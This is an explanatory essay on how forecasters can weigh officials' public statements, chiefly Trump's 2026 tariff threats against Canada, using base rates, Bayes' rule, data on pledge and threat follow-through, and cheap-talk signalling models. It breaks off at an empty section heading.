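# Public Statements as Evidence of Future Government Policy

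## What a public statement can and cannot tell a forecaster

Forecasters, traders, diplomats and companies use officials' speeches, interviews, press releases and social media posts as evidence of what a government will do next. These public statements are plentiful but hard to use, because leaders use much the same words to announce things that later happen and things that never do. Political scientists have studied the problem mainly through international crises and election pledges, while game theorists have modelled it as signalling, in which one side knows its own intentions and the other has to infer them.

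On 24 August 2026, for example, US President Donald Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social media platform, that tariffs on Canadian cars, trucks, automotive parts and steel "will be increased to 50%" on 1 January 2027. Trade talks between the US and Canada had collapsed three days earlier, and 50% tariffs on other Canadian goods had just taken effect. According to ABC News' *Trump says he'll impose new 50% tariffs on Canadian cars and steel* (2026), he gave no reason for waiting until January.

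The post appears to announce a decision Trump had already made. It gives a rate, a date and a list of goods, and sets no condition that the Canadian government could meet. But a president still has to sign something to raise a tariff, and more than three months later Trump had issued no executive order, according to the Reuters report *Charette says interim deal with U.S. deal possible after midterm defeats* (CP24, 2026).

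The statement may have been a conditional threat with the condition unspoken. Talks had just failed, and anyone in Ottawa could infer that the condition was to come back and sign. Or it may have been a bargaining demand, which differs from a conditional threat in that the speaker expects to settle for less. The failed deal would have cut the tariff on Canadian cars from 25% to 15%, and a threat of 50% moved the starting point for bargaining far in the other direction. BNN Bloomberg's *Automakers thought Canada was getting a trade deal. Then tariffs doubled* (2026) reports that some car industry sources saw it this way, because they took a deadline months away to mean that both sides were leaving room to agree. In Semafor's *Trump edges back to tariff maximalism to sway trade talks*, Drew Fagan, a former Canadian official, took a similar view of an earlier tariff notice that July, saying that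 Washington might issue rolling 30-day notices to raise the pressure.

A statement may also be a trial balloon, a proposal that an official floats to see who objects. In January 2026 Trump said on a Friday that he was considering tariffs on countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. The Washington Times (2026) reported the formal announcement a day later, which left little time to gauge objections.

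The August post may also have been meant for American voters more than for Canada. It praises American farmers as "great American Patriots", and midterm elections were ten weeks off. Gary Hufbauer, an economist, said in Axios' *The 2020 trade war president* (2019) that tariff threats "play very well to Trump's base". Or the post may only reflect Trump's mood. He posted it on a Monday, two days after Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said that the Americans "asked too much and offered too little". Some of Trump's threats come to nothing. William Reinsch, a trade specialist who advises the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, names two from the same summer in CSIS's *The Emperor's Wardrobe Malfunction*: a tariff on Canada over drifting wildfire smoke, and one on Spain for its lack of cooperation in the war with Iran.

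These readings overlap, and Trump himself may not have known which would turn out to be right. But they imply different odds of the tariff taking effect on 1 January. If he had made the decision, only a deal or a change of mind would stop the tariff. If he was angry, the post is weak evidence of what would happen in January.

### Threats, promises and other kinds of statement

The grammar of an official's statement does not settle whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future," which could be any of the three. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this aspect of a statement its illocutionary force, and a forecaster has to work it out from the circumstances.

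A threat is a statement that the speaker will impose a harm unless the target does, or stops doing, something. Good Morning America's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on Canada* (2026) reported an unusually clear one. Trump wrote on 24 January 2026 that "If Canada makes a deal with China", all Canadian goods would face a 100% tariff. A bluff is a threat that the speaker does not intend to carry out if the target defies it. A promise commits the speaker to something the audience wants, and the same words can be a threat to one audience and a promise to another. For example, before the August tariffs Canada told Washington that it would retaliate, which was a threat to Washington and a promise to Canadian manufacturers. Canada retaliated in September.

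A warning is a statement that someone or something other than the speaker will cause harm. The head of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce gave one when she said that the tariffs would raise costs for Americans, since she had no power to raise those costs herself. Officials often phrase threats as warnings, which avoids committing them to act. A prediction is a claim about the future that commits the speaker to no action, such as Trump's remark in January that the stock market would keep rising. A denial rejects a claim about what the government has done or intends to do. Trump made one that same week when he said he would not use force to take Greenland.

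An order is a different kind of evidence because officials start carrying it out. The 50% tariffs that took effect in August began with a White House fact sheet in July, which gave a start date 30 days away. On the eve of the deadline, the US customs agency told businesses in a bulletin that its officers would enforce the new rates as soon as the deadline passed, according to Michigan Public's *Hours after U.S. imposes tariffs, Canada says it'll strike back* (2026). For forecasting whether importers would pay the new rates on Saturday morning, that bulletin was more useful than any number of posts.

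By these definitions, the post of 24 August is not an order. Strictly, it is not a threat either, because it has no "unless" condition. Most people still treated it as a threat, which seems right given the collapsed talks.

### Why a sincere statement can be a poor forecast

Even if Trump meant every word, his post would show only what he intended at the time, not what the US government will end up doing. The date in the post was four months away, which left time for the policy to change. A trade deal with Canada, for example, could cancel the tariff. Trump and Carney are due to meet at a summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Canada eyes trade deal with Trump within two weeks* (Percival, 2026) reports that Canadian officials see the meeting as a "prime opportunity" for an agreement, and that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, hopes to put proposed terms before Trump by the end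 of the year.

Courts can also overturn a policy after a leader has followed through on it. In 2025 Trump put double-digit import taxes on almost every country, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck them down and opened the way to refunds (Wiseman and Gillies, 2026, *U.S. hits Canada with 50% tariffs, invoking a notorious Great Depression law*). Congress is less able to stop the tariffs on Canada. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but they would need two-thirds of each to overturn the tariffs over a presidential veto.

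The August talks are an even clearer example. On Tuesday the 18th, Trump announced that his administration had reached a deal with Carney's, and both governments sounded optimistic, according to the Washington Examiner's *US-Canada trade deal collapses as Trump's 50% tariffs go into effect* (2026). By midnight on Friday there was no deal. Greer blamed new Canadian demands, while Carney blamed last-minute changes to the American terms. Even if everyone was honest on Tuesday, the announcement was a poor guide to where things would stand on Saturday.

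A leader can also issue a threat with little intention of carrying it out and then find it hard to back down. Barry Appleton, a trade lawyer, told Wiseman and Gillies that both governments had committed themselves in public, "which is how escalation stops being a choice".

Whether a president means a tariff threat and whether the tariff takes effect on time are separate questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance he means the threat, a 60% chance that the tariff takes effect on time if he means it, and a 10% chance that it does so if he doesn't. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50. A forecaster who became certain that the president was sincere could raise that only to 60%.

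### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A forecast needs a starting point that does not depend on the latest statement. This is usually a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The cases the forecaster treats as comparable are called the reference class, and choosing a different class can change the base rate a lot.

Trump has carried out some of his trade threats but not others. In his first term he withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade pact, put tariffs on allies' steel and escalated the trade conflict with China. He did not leave the North American trade agreement or the World Trade Organization, and by mid-2019 he had not imposed the car tariffs he had threatened. Axios' *Trump's threat rollercoaster* (2019), which compiled the list, concluded that nobody could dismiss any of his threats straight away.

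Narrower reference classes suggest different forecasts. The tariff notice of July 2026 cited a specific statute, Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, and the tariffs took effect. The Greenland tariffs of January had no such backing. Trump named eight countries, a 10% rate and a start date of 1 February, but Axios' *Trump announces tariffs on 8 NATO allies* (2026) noted that it was unclear what legal authority he would use. Four days later he dropped them, citing the "framework of a future deal" (ArcticToday, *Trump rules out force, tariffs, says Greenland deal framework reached*, 2026). The August post on cars falls between these two cases. It came with no order, but the existing 25% car tariff rests on a trade statute, so an increase probably needs less new legal justification than the Greenland tariffs did. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate of follow-through, but researchers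 have measured it on much larger sets.

After fixing a base rate, the forecaster must decide how far the new statement should move it. That depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the event is coming than if it is not. In statistics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* explains, "likelihood" means how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence. Here, it is the chance of seeing the post if a tariff is coming. It is easily confused with the chance of a tariff given the post, which is what the forecaster wants to know and can be a very different number.

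Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. In the odds form that Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, sets out, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after it. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the prior odds of a new tariff at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. The president then threatens the tariff, and the forecaster judges that he is three times as likely to do so if the tariff is coming as if it is not. The posterior odds are 3 to 9, a 25% chance, so the tariff is still less likely than not, even though a ratio of 3 is respectable evidence. Yudkowsky's example of a medical test that comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones has the same ratio.

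In a hypothetical set of 100 such situations, 10 end in a tariff and 90 do not. The president posts a threat in 6 of the 10 and in 18 of the 90, so tariffs follow 6 of the 24 threats.

If the president instead posts a threat 60% of the time whether or not a tariff is coming, he does so in 6 of the 10 cases with a tariff and 54 of the 90 without one. Tariffs then follow 6 of 60 threats, so the chance of a tariff after a threat is 10%, the same as the forecaster's starting estimate. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the threat should not change the forecast. Capital letters don't alter that unless the president saves them for threats he means. A 100% tariff would hurt more than a 10% one, which may be a good reason to prepare for it, but the greater harm doesn't make it more likely.

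The different readings of the August post affect this ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. If Trump would have written the same post to open a negotiation or to please farmers, the post does little to undermine those explanations. A signed order would do much more to undermine them.

How much a forecaster learns from a statement also depends on the event being forecast. Forecasters learned little from the 24 August post about whether Trump would put further pressure on Canada, since that was already likely. They learned much more about whether a 50% tariff on trucks would start on 1 January, because hardly anyone would have picked out that rate and date beforehand, and a president who planned them would probably announce them. The same post can therefore have a ratio close to 1 for the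 broad question and a large ratio for the narrow one.

### Two errors and who pays for them

A forecaster can believe an empty threat, such as the Greenland tariffs, or dismiss a real one, such as the Canadian tariffs. When the White House announced the Canadian tariffs in July, Fortune (2026) observed that there was time to negotiate and that Trump had not always followed through. Reinsch, in CSIS's *Tariff Follies Scene 47*, thought that "we may be heading for another TACO moment", referring to the joke that "Trump Always Chickens Out". The tariffs took effect three days later than planned, and an importer who had relied on the joke would have had to pay 50%. Reinsch had written only "may", though, and a single miss is little evidence about anyone's judgement.

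For a trader, the cost of each error depends on market prices. Choe (2026) reports in *Trump TACO trade roars as stocks recover half of yesterday's loss* that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 2.1% on 20 January over Trump's Greenland tariff threat and rose 1.2% the next day when he backed off. Someone who sold $1 million of the index at the first day's close and bought it back at the second's gave up about $12,000. If the tariffs had been real, the same sale might have been a good trade. Reinsch wrote that by August markets had begun to react less to such threats and had moved little after the Canadian announcement. When prices already reflect an expected climbdown, protection against a real tariff is cheap, and wrongly dismissing the threat costs more than wrongly believing it.

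A diplomat who believes an empty threat may give away something that is hard to get back. In 2025 Trump suspended talks because of Canada's planned 3% levy on American technology companies. Canada abandoned the levy and the talks resumed, but the next month Good Morning America reported new US tariffs on Canada. Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, now warns that accepting permanent baseline tariffs in an interim deal would make tariff-free trade much harder to restore. But if Ottawa dismisses the threat and the 50% rate takes effect, Canadian car plants will be damaged. Janice Charette, who holds Verheul's old job, told Reuters that "we have to take seriously everything President Trump says".

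A government can take a threat seriously without giving in to it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tariff would cost Canada 20 units. Preparing would cost 1 unit and save 5 of the 20 if the tariff came, while a concession would cost 10 and avert the tariff. Preparing is worthwhile if the probability of the tariff is above 20%, and conceding only if it is above 50%. At the 25% probability in the earlier example, Canada should prepare but not concede.

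A forecaster whose only stake is an accuracy score faces neither consequence. Under the Brier score, a common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The rule treats errors in either direction alike, and forecasters minimize their average penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. Charette's approach is sensible for a negotiator, but a forecaster who imitated it by putting 60% on tariffs that arrive a quarter of the time would average a penalty of 0.31, compared with 0.19 for someone who put 25% on them.

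## How often officials do what they say

Researchers have measured how often officials follow through on several kinds of statement, and the rates vary widely. Parties in government carry out most of their election pledges at least in part, while Trump had carried out only about a quarter of his tariff threats by January 2026. This gap partly reflects real differences in follow-through and partly differences in how researchers count it. A follow-through rate is the share of a defined set of threats or promises that officials later carry out, under stated rules, and changing the rules alone can double the rate.

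### Election pledges

The best data are on election pledges. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) traced over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in the United States, Canada and ten European countries. It concluded that many parties that enter government are highly likely to do what they promised. But in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that elected politicians try to keep their promises.

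An earlier manuscript of the paper, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), uses a slightly smaller sample of 18,743 pledges. Governing parties in that sample at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%.

A statement counted as a pledge only if it committed the party to something that a researcher could later check. "We support" counted the same as "we promise" if the action was specific. A line such as "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" did not count, despite its firm wording, because nobody could show that a government had broken it. The 59% figure therefore does not cover the vaguest campaign statements.

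When the researchers tested how well they agreed with each other, they agreed less on what counted as a pledge than on whether a party had fulfilled it. Nine of them marked the pledges in part of a Canadian manifesto, and the average agreement between any two was 74%. When seven of them judged whether parties had fulfilled 40 pledges fully, partially or not at all, the average was 93%.

The 59% is higher because it counts partly fulfilled pledges as fulfilled and includes 755 pledges to leave something unchanged. Governments kept 89% of those 755, often by doing nothing. Without those pledges, the rate is 56%.

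Parties that lose elections also see many of their pledges come true. In Germany, 45% of opposition parties' pledges did. Some of these matched what the winners had promised, and others were uncontroversial measures that any government would have passed. So much of what governing parties promise would probably have happened without the promise, and the 59% overstates how much a forecaster learns from reading a manifesto.

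Pledge fulfilment varies widely by type of government. British governments, all of them single-party with a parliamentary majority, at least partly fulfilled 86% of their pledges. In Sweden, the figure was 87% for single-party minority governments and 68% for the majority coalition. After allowing for economic growth, time in office and other factors, Thomson and colleagues estimated that the odds of fulfilment in a majority coalition were 0.34 times those in a single-party majority government. For example, a pledge with an 80% chance under a single-party majority (an invented figure) would have a 58% chance under a majority coalition. This estimate is uncertain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared governments only within the same country and added further controls.

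Within coalitions, pledges were more likely to be kept if they came from the prime minister's party or if a coalition partner had also made them. Whether the party got the relevant ministry made no detectable difference. This is surprising, because a forecaster would expect a party to be more likely to keep its farming pledges if it went on to run the agriculture ministry.

Parties do not seem to promise less when they expect to be able to do less, since coalition parties keep their pledges less often than other parties. American Republicans regularly promised a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. Such a pledge can please supporters or leave room for bargaining even if it has no chance of being kept. Other pledges fail after the election because of constraints the party could not remove. Cambridge University Press,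 in a blog post on research into broken promises, gives the example of the British Conservatives' pledge to cut net migration, which ran into European free-movement rules and employers who relied on migrant workers.

Most of what politicians say is not in their manifestos. In *Party rhetoric isn't usually empty talk*, Bischof looked at what 67 parties in 12 countries said about nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. The more a party talked against nuclear power, the more likely it was to push for matching policy in parliament. But the study covered only one issue, at a time when voters were watching it closely. It also counted bills and proposals, which are much easier to produce than closing a power station is. Bischof found no such link between talk and action for governing parties that spoke in favour of nuclear power.

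### Recent American presidents

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, has tracked the campaign promises of the last three presidents. It rates promises on results regardless of effort, so a promise counts as kept only if the president fully enacts it, and as a compromise if he enacts part of it.

| President | Promises tracked | Kept | Compromise | Broken | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
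| Obama, first term | over 500 | 47% | 26% | 23% | 4% |
| Trump, first term | 102 | 24% | 23% | 54% | none |
| Biden | 99 | 33% | 32% | 34% | none |
| Trump, second term, to August 2026 | 75 | 20% | 4% | 4% | 72% |

The Obama figures are from WUSF's *On Campaign Promises Report Card, Obama Did 'Pretty Well'* (2013). The figures for Biden and Trump's first term are from Jacobson and Putterman's *Did Joe Biden keep these 99 promises?* (2025). The last row is from PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter*.

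PolitiFact found that Biden kept a third of his promises, not counting compromises. If compromises count, as partial fulfilment does in the academic work, the figures are 66% for Biden, 73% for Obama and 46% for Trump's first term. Even these figures are only loosely comparable with the 59% for governing parties, because PolitiFact's journalists chose which promises to follow. Jacobson and Putterman also warn against comparing Obama with the other two presidents, because PolitiFact tracked five times as many promises for him.

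Trump's second term shows how much a rate can depend on whether unfinished promises are counted. By August he had kept 15 of 75 promises, or 20%, but he had kept 71% of the 21 that PolitiFact had given a final rating. Neither figure is a good forecast of his final rate. The 71% is probably too high because quick promises, such as pardons, are rated first, while the 20% counts unfinished promises as failures. His pace was similar to Biden's. *Trump says he's kept all of his campaign promises* (Jacobson and Sherman, 2026) reports that Trump had kept about 19% after 13 months. Biden had kept 16 of 99 after a year and finished with 33.

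Officials' own counts are much higher. Six months into the term, the White House said in *President Trump Has Kept His Promises* (2025) that Trump had delivered on a list of "20 core promises", including lower costs and greater public safety. The list came from his campaign, but the White House judged the results itself, and "public safety" is broad enough that almost any fall in crime would count as keeping the promise. PolitiFact rated his promise to bring down everyday prices as stalled. It rated his promise to end taxes on Social Security, the public pension, as a compromise, because he gave a temporary tax break to people over 65 but left the tax in place.

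Whether a president keeps a promise depends a good deal on whose approval it needs. Biden rejoined the World Health Organization and lifted the ban on transgender people in the military by executive order. His promises of a $15 minimum wage and a ban on assault weapons needed Congress, which passed neither. He tried to cancel student debt without Congress, and the Supreme Court stopped him. A forecaster who sorted promises by who had to approve them would probably do better than one who applied the same 33% to all.

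### Central bank guidance

Central banks sometimes set interest rates differently from what they said they would, even though they choose their words more carefully than presidents do and usually control the rate they are talking about. One reason is that some of their statements are forecasts rather than commitments. *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012), by Jeffrey Campbell and three colleagues, distinguishes the two. In "Delphic" guidance, named after the Greek oracle, the bank forecasts the economy and what it will probably do in response. In "Odyssean" guidance, named after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast, the bank commits itself in advance and accepts that it may later regret doing so.

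A central bank that departs from its guidance has broken a promise only if the guidance was Odyssean. If it was Delphic, the bank made a bad forecast. Because the two kinds of guidance can sound alike, it can be hard to tell which happened.

In November 2020, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate to 0.1% and said it would not raise it until inflation was sustainably within its target range of 2% to 3%. From February 2021, it added that it did not expect inflation to meet that condition until 2024 at the earliest. The bank had promised to wait for inflation and had only forecast the date, but many Australians remembered the date, and some took out mortgages relying on it. Inflation reached 5.1% in early 2022, and the bank began raising its rate in May, reaching 3.1% by December. In November 2022, Philip Lowe, then the bank's governor, apologised to people who had borrowed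 because of what the bank had said.

The Reserve Bank of Australia roughly kept to the condition it had set for raising interest rates, but its date was off by about two years. Forecasters in 2021 had no reason to doubt the bank's sincerity. It was even buying government bonds to hold down the yield on one that matured in April 2024, though it gave this up in November 2021 as investors came to expect earlier rate rises. Forecasters should have asked how likely inflation was to stay low for three years, which the bank did not know much better than anyone else.

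### Tariff threats

Trump has followed through on his tariff threats much less often. Nicole Gorton-Caratelli and Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics reviewed 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations dating from his election in November 2024 to late January 2026. He had followed through on about a quarter, and had withdrawn or not yet imposed about 43% (Treasury & Risk, 2026).

Those two groups account for roughly 12 and 21 of the 49. The other 16 or so are probably tariffs he imposed only in part and investigations that were still open, since the analysts also counted threats that had led to an investigation.

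The rate depends on how a forecaster counts the 16 uncertain cases. If the forecaster drops them all as unresolved, Trump carried out 12 of 33, or 36%. If all 16 eventually became full tariffs, the figure would be 28 of 49, or 57%. The South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump carries out only 1 in 4 tariff threats* gives the lowest of these rates in its headline, which also leaves out the investigations. An investigation differs from a threat because it is a legal step towards a tariff, and an official can open one without having promised any particular result.

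The 43% is also a mixture of threats that Trump abandoned, threats that he dropped in return for something, and threats that were not yet due. Some were less than two weeks old. In mid-January he announced tariffs on countries that trade with Iran, "effective immediately", and Nadeau, in *When Is a Tariff Threat Not a Tariff Threat?*, found that nothing had followed by the end of the month. That threat already looked abandoned because the tariffs were supposed to start at once, whereas a threat set for the summer would still have been open.

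Bloomberg's analysts found that the threats Trump walked back tended to be the most attention-grabbing, which would have sharply raised the average American tariff or endangered the trade truce with China. Because people remember these threats best, anyone who estimates his follow-through from memory will probably guess too low. Nadeau lists some threats that he did carry out, including a baseline tariff on nearly all countries and tariffs over fentanyl. Bloomberg's *Trump's Tariffs Do Bite But Unrealized Threats Are Stacking Up* (2026) reports that he has imposed more tariffs than any president in at least a century.

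Comparing the size of the tariffs imposed with those announced gives a different result. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world under a law on economic emergencies. York and Kraschel (2025), in *IEEPA Tariffs Are Down from April Threats*, calculated that the emergency tariffs as first proposed would have added 23.2 percentage points to the average tariff on American imports. Those in force by mid-November added 10.8 points, or 47% as much. An importer would have been badly wrong about these tariffs either by assuming that Trump always backs down or by believing the April figures.

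Even when an announced tariff takes effect, importers pay less than the announced rate. The average official rate was 25.7% in December 2025, but the tariffs collected that year came to less than half of the announced rates, according to Smith (2026), in *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates*. In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Trump had imposed. York and Durante, who track tariffs for the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, estimate that the new ones have not fully replaced them.

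That ruling also makes Bloomberg's count harder to use now, because the count covers only a period when Trump could impose an emergency tariff by signing an order. Since February he has had to rely on other trade laws, several of which require an investigation first. This could lower his follow-through, since tariffs are now harder to impose while threats are as easy to make as before. It could also raise it, if he now makes most of his threats after the required investigation is done.

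A newer database could support a better estimate. In October 2026, Brown University announced TiRADE, which contains nearly 750 statements in which Trump put a number on a tariff. According to the Watson School of International and Public Affairs' *Global Linkages Lab launches TiRADE, a free database of US tariff statements*, each entry is marked as a threat, an announcement or an implemented rate, and only about a third of the source records are executive orders. The announcement gives no follow-through rate, and dividing the implemented entries by the threatened ones would not produce one, because a tariff threatened in five speeches and imposed once would count as five threats and one implemented tariff. A researcher would first have to group the statements by tariff, then allow each threat the same length of time to be carried out.

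### Why an uncarried threat need not be a bluff

A promise that nobody carries out has failed. A threat that nobody carries out may have worked, because the target gave in.

Suppose a government makes 100 threats and means 40 of them. Targets cannot tell sincere threats from bluffs, and half of them comply. They therefore comply with 20 of the sincere threats and 30 of the bluffs, and the government has no reason to carry out any of these 50. The targets of the other 50 threats defy it, and it carries out the 20 it meant among these.

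The government meant 40% of its 100 threats, but an observer who counts them all finds that it carried out only 20% and may conclude that the rest were bluffs. The observed rate is lower because of a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the cases observed are not a random sample of all cases. Here, some targets complied, so the government did not have to carry out the sincere threats it had made to them. Among the 50 threats that were defied, it carried out 20, or 40%.

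A trader who wants to know whether a threatened tariff will take effect should start from 20%, because it doesn't matter to them why a tariff never came. A government deciding whether to defy the threat should instead start from 40%.

The 40% matches the share of sincere threats only because the targets were guessing. In practice, targets may be able to tell which threats are sincere. Suppose they comply with 30 of the 40 sincere threats and only 20 of the 60 bluffs. They still comply with half of all threats, but the defied threats now include 10 sincere ones and 40 bluffs, so only 20% are sincere. Looking only at defied threats would make the government seem less sincere than it is. A target that relied on the 20% rate and started defying every threat would find that 40% were sincere.

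When Trump does not carry out a threat, it is sometimes unclear whether the threat worked or was a bluff. In March 2025 he threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits if the European Union did not remove a planned 50% tariff on American whiskey. *These Trump tariff threats never materialized in 2025* (Grantham-Philips, 2025) reports that the EU postponed its whiskey tariff and that the 200% tariff never came. The threat may have worked, but the EU had its own reasons to delay while it negotiated a wider trade deal. Trump had also demanded immediate removal, not a postponement, so calling the outcome a victory would overstate what he got, though it does not prove he was bluffing.

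Trump's threats against the film industry are easier to judge. He announced a 100% tariff on foreign films in May 2025 and again in September, but had not imposed it by the end of the year. He had not asked any government for a concession, so the reason must be something else, such as delay, legal doubts or loss of interest. The 100% tariff on medicines, due on 1 October 2025, is an intermediate case because it exempted companies that were building factories in the US, and the administration made deals with some drug companies on prices.

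A count of how often officials carry out their threats would be more informative if it also recorded what they demanded and how the target responded. Otherwise, the threats counted as unfulfilled will include some that became unnecessary because the target complied.

### Military threats and sanctions

Scholars of war and sanctions have collected threats in this way for years. Todd Sechser's dataset, *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), contains 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened military force if it refused. A compellent threat is meant to make the target act. The dataset excludes threats meant to stop a country from acting, such as a warning not to invade, which would be hard to count because a successful one leaves nothing to observe.

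Sechser mainly studied whether threats work. He counted a threat as successful only if the target met the demands without large-scale fighting, which happened in fewer than half of the cases. He also noted that states usually make these threats against much weaker opponents, which makes the failures more surprising. So many targets, including weak ones, either did not believe the threat or preferred fighting to giving in.

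That is a compliance rate, which forecasters should not mistake for a follow-through rate. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows the difference. The United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and prepared to attack if it did not. The Soviet Union withdrew them, and the US did not attack. A count like Bloomberg's would record this as a threat that was not carried out, although few historians would call it a bluff. The US also secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, so the threat was not a pure success. In January 1991, by contrast, Iraq ignored a deadline to leave Kuwait, and an American-led coalition began bombing within two days. A dataset containing only cases like Iraq's would make military threats look almost perfectly reliable.

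Research on economic sanctions used to have a similar problem. Older datasets mostly covered sanctions that governments had imposed, so they left out many of the cases in which a threat was enough. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset was an attempt to fix this. The 2014 version, by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It records whether each dispute ended at the threat stage or after sanctions began, and whether the target gave in fully or partly, the two sides settled, or the sender gave up.

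Dividing the number of TIES cases that ended in sanctions by the total does not give a follow-through rate, because governments sometimes impose sanctions without threatening them first. The right calculation would take only the cases that began with a threat, remove those in which the target gave in, and find the share of the remaining cases in which sanctions followed. Even that figure would be a doubtful starting point for judging a threat posted on Truth Social. The data end in 2005, and a government that threatened sanctions through its foreign ministry had usually done more preparation than a president writing a social media post.

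### The Greenland tariffs under different counting rules

Measures of how often officials do what they say depend heavily on the rules for classifying their threats. For example, Trump threatened eight NATO allies with tariffs of up to 25% because he wanted the United States to acquire Greenland, then dropped the threat, citing only a framework for a future deal.

A Bloomberg-style count would simply record that he withdrew the threat. That is all a trader who had bet on tariffs starting on 1 February needs to know, because the bet lost.

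By Sechser's standard, the threat failed, because success requires the target to meet the demand and Denmark still had Greenland when Trump withdrew the tariffs. A sanctions researcher using the TIES categories would find the outcome harder to classify, since it could be a negotiated settlement, a partial concession or a case of the sender giving up. Nadeau thinks Trump would probably argue that he got the framework only because of the threat. That may be true, but a framework for future talks is much less than the territory he demanded, and Denmark would have to make a real concession for the threat to count as a partial success.

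There is also good reason to think that he backed down. American shares had fallen sharply the day before, and the dispute had nearly started a trade war with Europe. If the allies' concession was small and the harm from going ahead had just become obvious, that harm is the more likely explanation for his decision.

Trump may have intended to impose the Greenland tariffs when he announced them on Saturday and changed his mind by Wednesday, so backing down does not show that he was bluffing. He did so eleven days before the deadline, and nobody found out what he would have done if share prices had held steady and the Europeans had offered nothing. The case therefore counts as a miss in a tally of tariffs that started on time, but should be recorded as unknown in a tally of bluffs.

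## When words that cost nothing still carry information

Announcing the Greenland tariffs cost Trump nothing. Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and does not bind the speaker. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds the condition that the listener cannot verify it.

A signal is cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, even if other people's reactions to it cause losses. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, gives the example of a signal that is free to send but leads someone else to take $100 from the sender. A signal that costs $100 to send, however others react, is a costly signal. By this definition, a post that makes share prices fall is cheap talk.

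A listener can sometimes learn from a statement that anyone could make without penalty. Trager (2010), *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, illustrates this with a hiring example. If an employer pays experienced applicants more and cannot check their claims, everyone will claim experience. But if the better-paid job is flying a plane and the other is serving drinks on it, a novice has a good reason to be honest. Lying still carries no penalty in itself, but an employer who believed the lie would have the novice fly the plane.

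### How much a biased official can convey

The standard model of cheap talk comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The two prefer somewhat different actions, and b is the difference between those actions.

Suppose an official knows the probability of a new tariff, but a company does not and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The company wants its preparations to match the true probability. The official wants the company to prepare as if the probability were higher by b, perhaps to encourage it to move production to the United States. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the company does and what that side wants.

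Let b be 1/20, or 5 percentage points. If the company believed exact numbers, an official who knew the probability was 30% would say 35%. Once the company learned to subtract 5 points, the official would add 10, and exact numbers would soon carry no information.

An official who wants the company to prepare for a slightly higher probability than the true one can still be credible by using rough categories. The official can say "unlikely" for probabilities below about 13%, "possible" for 13% to 47% and "likely" for anything higher. The company does best to prepare for the middle of the stated range, which is about 7%, 30% or 73%. If the official knows that the probability is 20%, they would like the company to prepare for 25%. Saying "possible" overshoots that by 5 points and saying "likely" overshoots it by 48, so the official truthfully says "possible".

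At each boundary, the official must be indifferent between the two neighbouring words. At 13.3%, for example, the official wants the company to prepare for 18.3%, which is exactly halfway between 6.7% and 30%. For this to work at every boundary, each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, or 20 points here, so the three ranges are about 13, 33 and 53 points wide. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to

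Nw + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Because w must be positive, the maximum number of messages is the largest N for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. At b = 1/20, this expression is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the maximum is three. At b = 1/4, it is already 1 for two messages, so only one message is possible and the company learns nothing.

| Official's bias (b) | Most messages possible | Company's typical error |
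|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 6 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13 points |
| 0.10 | 2 | 18 points |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 29 points |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared error. With a bias of 5 points, three vague words cut the company's error by more than half.

Officials may therefore speak vaguely because a more precise statement would not be believed, rather than to be evasive. Farrell and Gibbons cite Jeremy Stein, who applied the model to the US Federal Reserve and found that its announcements about future policy could be credible but not completely precise. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, before the sender learns the facts, both sides would prefer the version with the most messages, so the official in the example also loses from the company's suspicion.

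The ranges also differ in width. An official who tends to exaggerate a risk uses "likely" for more than half the scale and "unlikely" for a much narrower range. The reverse holds for officials who play risks down. For example, a finance minister's admission of trouble during a bank run is much more informative than a reassurance.

### Babbling

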